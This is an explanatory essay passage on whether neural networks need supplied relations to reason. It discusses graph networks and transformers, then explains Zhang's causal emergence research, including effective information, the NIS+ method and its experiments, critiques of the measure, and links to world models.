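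Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told him that it introduces a completely new code with a "crazy recursive construction". The proof is reasoning in the strict, logical sense, far beyond predicting how balls will move or answering questions about coloured shapes.

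The proof's implications for architecture are less clear. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model" and does not describe its design. It says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

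OpenAI has disclosed more about its gpt-oss models, whose weights it released in August 2025. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), they are transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger model has about 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion for each token. It nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests.

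The gpt-oss models refute the claim that a network must be given relations to reason well. If the model behind the Unique Games proof is also a transformer, which OpenAI has not said, then the claim is also false for research mathematics. Larger general-purpose networks have largely learned to recombine familiar parts by themselves, which Battaglia and colleagues had doubted. The weaker claim that a network needs some relational structure to reason well could still be true, because transformers also compute on pairs of things.

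### When supplied relations still help

Learning which things interact takes data, so supplying the relations should help most when data are scarce or the relations are already known. Hamrick and colleagues measured this in the gluing experiment by comparing the graph network that connected all pairs of blocks with one that had edges only between blocks that touched. The second network scored 183 points more on average. In a related test, networks with only the contact edges were faster at learning to predict whether a partly glued tower would stand.

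The difference was greatest on towers with more blocks than any in training. Hamrick and colleagues retrained both graph networks without any towers of seven or ten blocks, and scored them on a scale where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means the best possible result. Neither network did noticeably worse on seven blocks, which was between sizes it had seen. On ten blocks, the score of the network with all pairs fell by 0.44, while that of the network with only the contacts fell by 0.05, which is within the margin of error.

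Some of this advantage came from the rules of the game. Glue works only between touching blocks, so the list of contacts also ruled out every illegal move. In the network that connected all pairs of blocks, 31% of moves were illegal. The networks were also small and dated from 2018, and a large modern transformer might learn to recognise contacts without help.

Even a correct graph can transmit information poorly. *Everything is Connected* gives the example of bottlenecks, where messages from many nodes have to pass through a few. One compromise is the graph transformer, which can connect every node to every other node but receives the known graph as extra input. Joshi describes it as a way to benefit from the graph without being confined to it. Another option is to infer the graph from data and then pass messages along it, as Zhang's group did with the Gumbel Graph Network.

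## How do graph networks connect to Zhang's later work on emergence and world models?

GGN and AIDD model a system part by part. In his later work, Zhang looks for descriptions with fewer variables, such as the position of a flock instead of the position of every bird, and asks whether they have stronger causal effects than the detailed ones. Researchers call it causal emergence when they do. This work continues the group's earlier project of building models automatically from data. But Zhang does not name graph networks as a source of the later ideas in any known talk or article, so their influence is an inference.

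Zhang's group has focused on causal emergence since 2022, according to Beijing Normal University, but Zhang had already opened an online reading group on the subject on 14 August 2021. According to the lecture abstract in the notice from jake, modellers usually work at one scale, but the puzzling features of complex systems appear in the step from one scale to another.

### Measuring causal emergence

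Erik Hoel and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013. They measure causal strength by effective information, which is how much a system's present state determines its next state, in bits, when all present states are equally likely. For a system with N states, the formula is

EI = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ log₂(fᵢⱼ / f̄ⱼ)

where fᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and f̄ⱼ is the average of that probability over all starting states. Treating the starting states as equally likely makes the result depend on the system's rules and not on which states happen to be common.

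Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and if it is in state 4 it stays there. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, and every f̄ⱼ is 1/4.

- Starting from 1, 2 or 3 gives log₂((1/3) / (1/4)) ≈ 0.415 bits.
- Starting from 4 gives log₂(1 / (1/4)) = 2 bits.
- The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

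Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one leaves two states. The system always stays in the one it is in, so its effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the detailed description, and the increase counts as causal emergence. The merge loses nothing useful for prediction, since where the system goes next doesn't depend on which of the three states it is in.

### How NIS+ finds a large-scale description

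Hoel's calculation requires the transition probabilities and a choice of which states to merge, but records of a real system usually include neither. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022), Zhang and Kaiwei Liu proposed a way to learn both. Their method, NIS, looks for large-scale dynamics that have high effective information and still predict the detailed system accurately. However, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey by Bing Yuan, Zhang and others, notes that NIS did not train its networks to maximise effective information directly.

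The improved version, NIS+, does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, describe it, with Zhang as the last author. *National Science Review* published the paper in 2024. One of their tests used 16 simulated birds, each with two numbers for position and two for velocity, which makes 64 measurements at each moment. NIS+ works as follows:

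1. **Compress.** An encoder transforms the 64 measurements into 64 new numbers, keeps the first few and discards the rest. For the birds, Yang and colleagues kept eight.
2. **Predict.** A small neural network takes these eight numbers and predicts their next values.
3. **Decode.** The encoder is invertible, meaning that it can also run backwards. NIS+ puts random numbers in the 56 empty places and converts the prediction back into 64 measurements.
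4. **Check.** The average error in the decoded prediction must stay below 0.3 standard deviations of the data.
5. **Maximise effective information.** A second network, g, works backwards in time and tries to recover the present eight numbers from the next eight. Training adjusts the encoder to make this easier.
6. **Compare scales.** Yang and colleagues repeat the process with different numbers of variables, including all 64, and compare the effective information.

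The fifth step works because effective information is high when each state leads to a predictable next state and different states lead to different ones. In the second case, the next state reveals which state came before. Training minimises

Σₜ [ w(xₜ) |yₜ − g(yₜ₊₁)| + λ |x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁| ]

where x stands for the measurements, x̂ for the decoded prediction, and y for the large-scale state. The number λ sets how much prediction errors count. The weight w makes up for uneven data. If a system spent 90% of its time in one large-scale state and 10% in another, for example, records of the first would get a weight of 0.56 and records of the second a weight of 5, as if the two had been equally common.

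The measurements here are continuous, and a description with more variables tends to have more effective information because it is larger. Yang and colleagues therefore divide effective information by the number of variables, so causal emergence in their results means more effective information per variable. A single number can score higher than 100 measurements while containing far less information in total.

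### Tests on epidemics, birds and brains

The first test used a simple model of an epidemic, in which the healthy and infected shares of the population determine what happens next. Yang and colleagues gave NIS+ only four noisy readings, two of each share. It learned dynamics close to the true ones. Over ten steps, it also predicted better than three other models: NIS, a plain neural network, and a variational autoencoder, which also compresses data.

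They then removed the training data in which a third of the population or less was healthy, which left 42,000 of the 63,000 data points, and tested the methods on the full range. NIS+ again had the smallest errors, and the differences between the methods grew. Its advantage over NIS suggests that maximising effective information helps a model to generalise. But the plain network and the autoencoder still did worse than NIS+ when they used the same weights and backward prediction, so something else must also help, probably the invertible encoder.

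In the test with birds, Yang and colleagues made two flocks turn at different rates. Four of the eight large-scale variables came to depend mainly on the positions of one flock and four on those of the other, although NIS+ received no labels showing which birds flew together. Its predictions followed both flocks closely at first but drifted over 50 steps. When the birds started outside the area covered in training, its errors grew with distance but remained smaller than those of NIS at every distance tested.

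A description of the whole flock can average out errors about individual birds, so adding noise to the measurements increased causal emergence until predictions became unreliable. Making the birds themselves turn at random reduced it, because the flocks gradually broke up and left less large-scale behaviour to describe.

These tests changed the starting conditions but kept the same rules and number of birds, so they provide little evidence about combinatorial generalisation. Unlike a graph network, an encoder built for 16 birds could not take 17 as input.

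Yang and colleagues also used brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, reducing each scan to 100 measurements. They trained NIS+ on 800 people and tested it on the other 30. Causal emergence was highest when NIS+ compressed the 100 measurements to a single number, which depended most on visual areas of the brain. For people at rest, it was highest with seven numbers, the same as the number of subsystems in the researchers' brain atlas.

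Yet over several steps, prediction errors grew more slowly with 27 numbers than with one, even though causal emergence was negative with 27. Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted, learning accidental features of its training data. That is a weak explanation, because the errors come from the 30 people left out of training, and overfitting should have made those predictions worse. It seems more likely that the brain data contain useful detail that one number cannot hold. The description with the most effective information per variable does not necessarily predict best.

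### Is the stronger causation real?

Eberhardt and Lee argued in 2022 that maximising effective information can produce ambiguous large-scale causes. If we merge states 3 and 4 in the four-state example, the effect of putting the system into the merged state depends on whether it is in state 3, which leads to 1, 2 or 3 at random, or state 4, which stays where it is. The order of the calculation also matters. Starting from state 4, the system is certain to remain in the merged state if we apply the detailed rule, but the chance is only two thirds if we merge first and average the two rules.

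Yang and colleagues reply that their limit on prediction errors prevents such problems. A description that merges states with different effects will usually predict the detailed system badly, and NIS+ will reject it. Without the limit, an encoder could also score well trivially by turning every state into zero, because the rule for all other values could then be anything, including one with enormous effective information.

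This answers the charge of ambiguity well, but the measure has another weakness. In the detailed description of the four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 together have a weight of three quarters. After they merge, the new state has a weight of one half, because the calculation treats the two remaining states as equally likely. If we kept the original weights, the coarse description would score 0.81 bits, exactly the same as the detailed one. The whole gain comes from the change in weights. An error limit would not help, because the two descriptions predict equally well.

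Hoel defended causal emergence more broadly in a talk to Zhang's reading group. According to the notice from 集智俱乐部, Hoel and a collaborator found cases of it with more than a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and genomics. This makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of one formula. But they also showed that the measures share a small set of ingredients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen unrelated tests.

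Zhang's group acknowledges that part of the problem is unsolved. In a Chinese summary of the 2023 survey, which Zhang reviewed, 集智俱乐部 calls the limit on prediction errors a partial solution and says it is still unknown whether there is always a single best description. The group has also developed another theory of emergence, based on how close a system's dynamics are to being reversible.

### World models and large models

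A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. An agent with a good world model can use it to test a plan before acting. Like many world models, NIS+ compresses what it observes, predicts how the compressed state will change and decodes the result. But it has no input for actions, so it can't predict what a particular action would do.

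Zhang's published remarks on world models are brief and come from joint papers. In the NIS+ paper, Yang, Zhang and their co-authors suggest that maximising effective information could help agents with world models perform well in a wider range of environments. They propose this as future work and report no experiment. The survey, published in *Entropy* in 2024, draws a parallel between methods for identifying causal emergence and reinforcement learning with world models, in which an agent learns by trial and error using such a model.

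In the survey, Zhang and his coauthors also ask how large language models suddenly acquire new abilities, and they hope that a quantitative theory of emergence will help explain this. They hope it will also help explain the origin of life. Neither paper applies NIS+ to a language model.

On 8 July 2025, Zhang and three other researchers launched a reading group on social simulations whose agents run on large language models. In their joint introduction, the most recent text considered here, published by 集智俱乐部, they say that such agents can reason, adapt and negotiate in ordinary language, and that their interactions can produce more complex social phenomena than those of agents with fixed rules. Zhang's 2019 Beijing talk also drew a contrast with hand-written rules. But the introduction was written on behalf of all four organisers, so it is only indirect evidence of Zhang's views on reasoning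 in large models.

None of these texts describes graph networks as a source of its ideas. The Chinese summary of the survey mentions graph neural networks only as part of another team's method for finding causes at several levels.

### What connects the two periods

The links Zhang states directly between graph networks and his later work concern tools and the overall project. On Zhang's own website, 集智俱乐部's *Publications* page lists graph networks, causal inference, information theory and deep learning as techniques for automated modelling, with identifying emergence as one of the aims. A Beijing Normal University page has a similar list, with the aim of discovering large-scale causal variables. Neither page explains how graph networks would help with either aim.

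Another stated link is the 2021 reading group, which the notice from jake presents as the fourth season of a series on the automated modelling of complex systems, the project GGN also belonged to. According to the notice, recent progress in deep learning has made general methods of coarse-graining possible, but graph networks are not singled out. The reading list includes several papers by Hoel and Brennan Klein on causal emergence in networks, but these treat networks as objects of study, not as a modelling tool.

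The papers show more continuity. GGN searches for hidden links that make a system's behaviour predictable, and NIS+ searches for hidden large-scale variables that do the same. Both learn a structure and its dynamics together from records of behaviour. A concern with causes also runs through both periods. AIDD tested whether its learned model could guide control, and NIS+ made causal strength part of the training objective. In 2025 the group returned to networks with *Coarse-graining network flow through statistical physics and machine learning*, whose first author, Zhang Zhang, was also the first author of the GGN paper.

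Other similarities may be coincidental. Pooling node values in a graph network block is a simple kind of coarse-graining. For systems made of many similar parts, NIS+ can apply the same small encoder to each part or group of parts, much as a graph network reuses its rules. Yang and colleagues suggest combining this design with convolutional networks.

The core of NIS+ predicts the large-scale state with an ordinary feed-forward network, not a graph network. When that state is a single number, as in the brain experiment, there are no relations between variables to represent. A graph network could be useful where the large-scale state has several interacting parts, such as flocks that avoid one another, but the NIS+ experiments did not test this.
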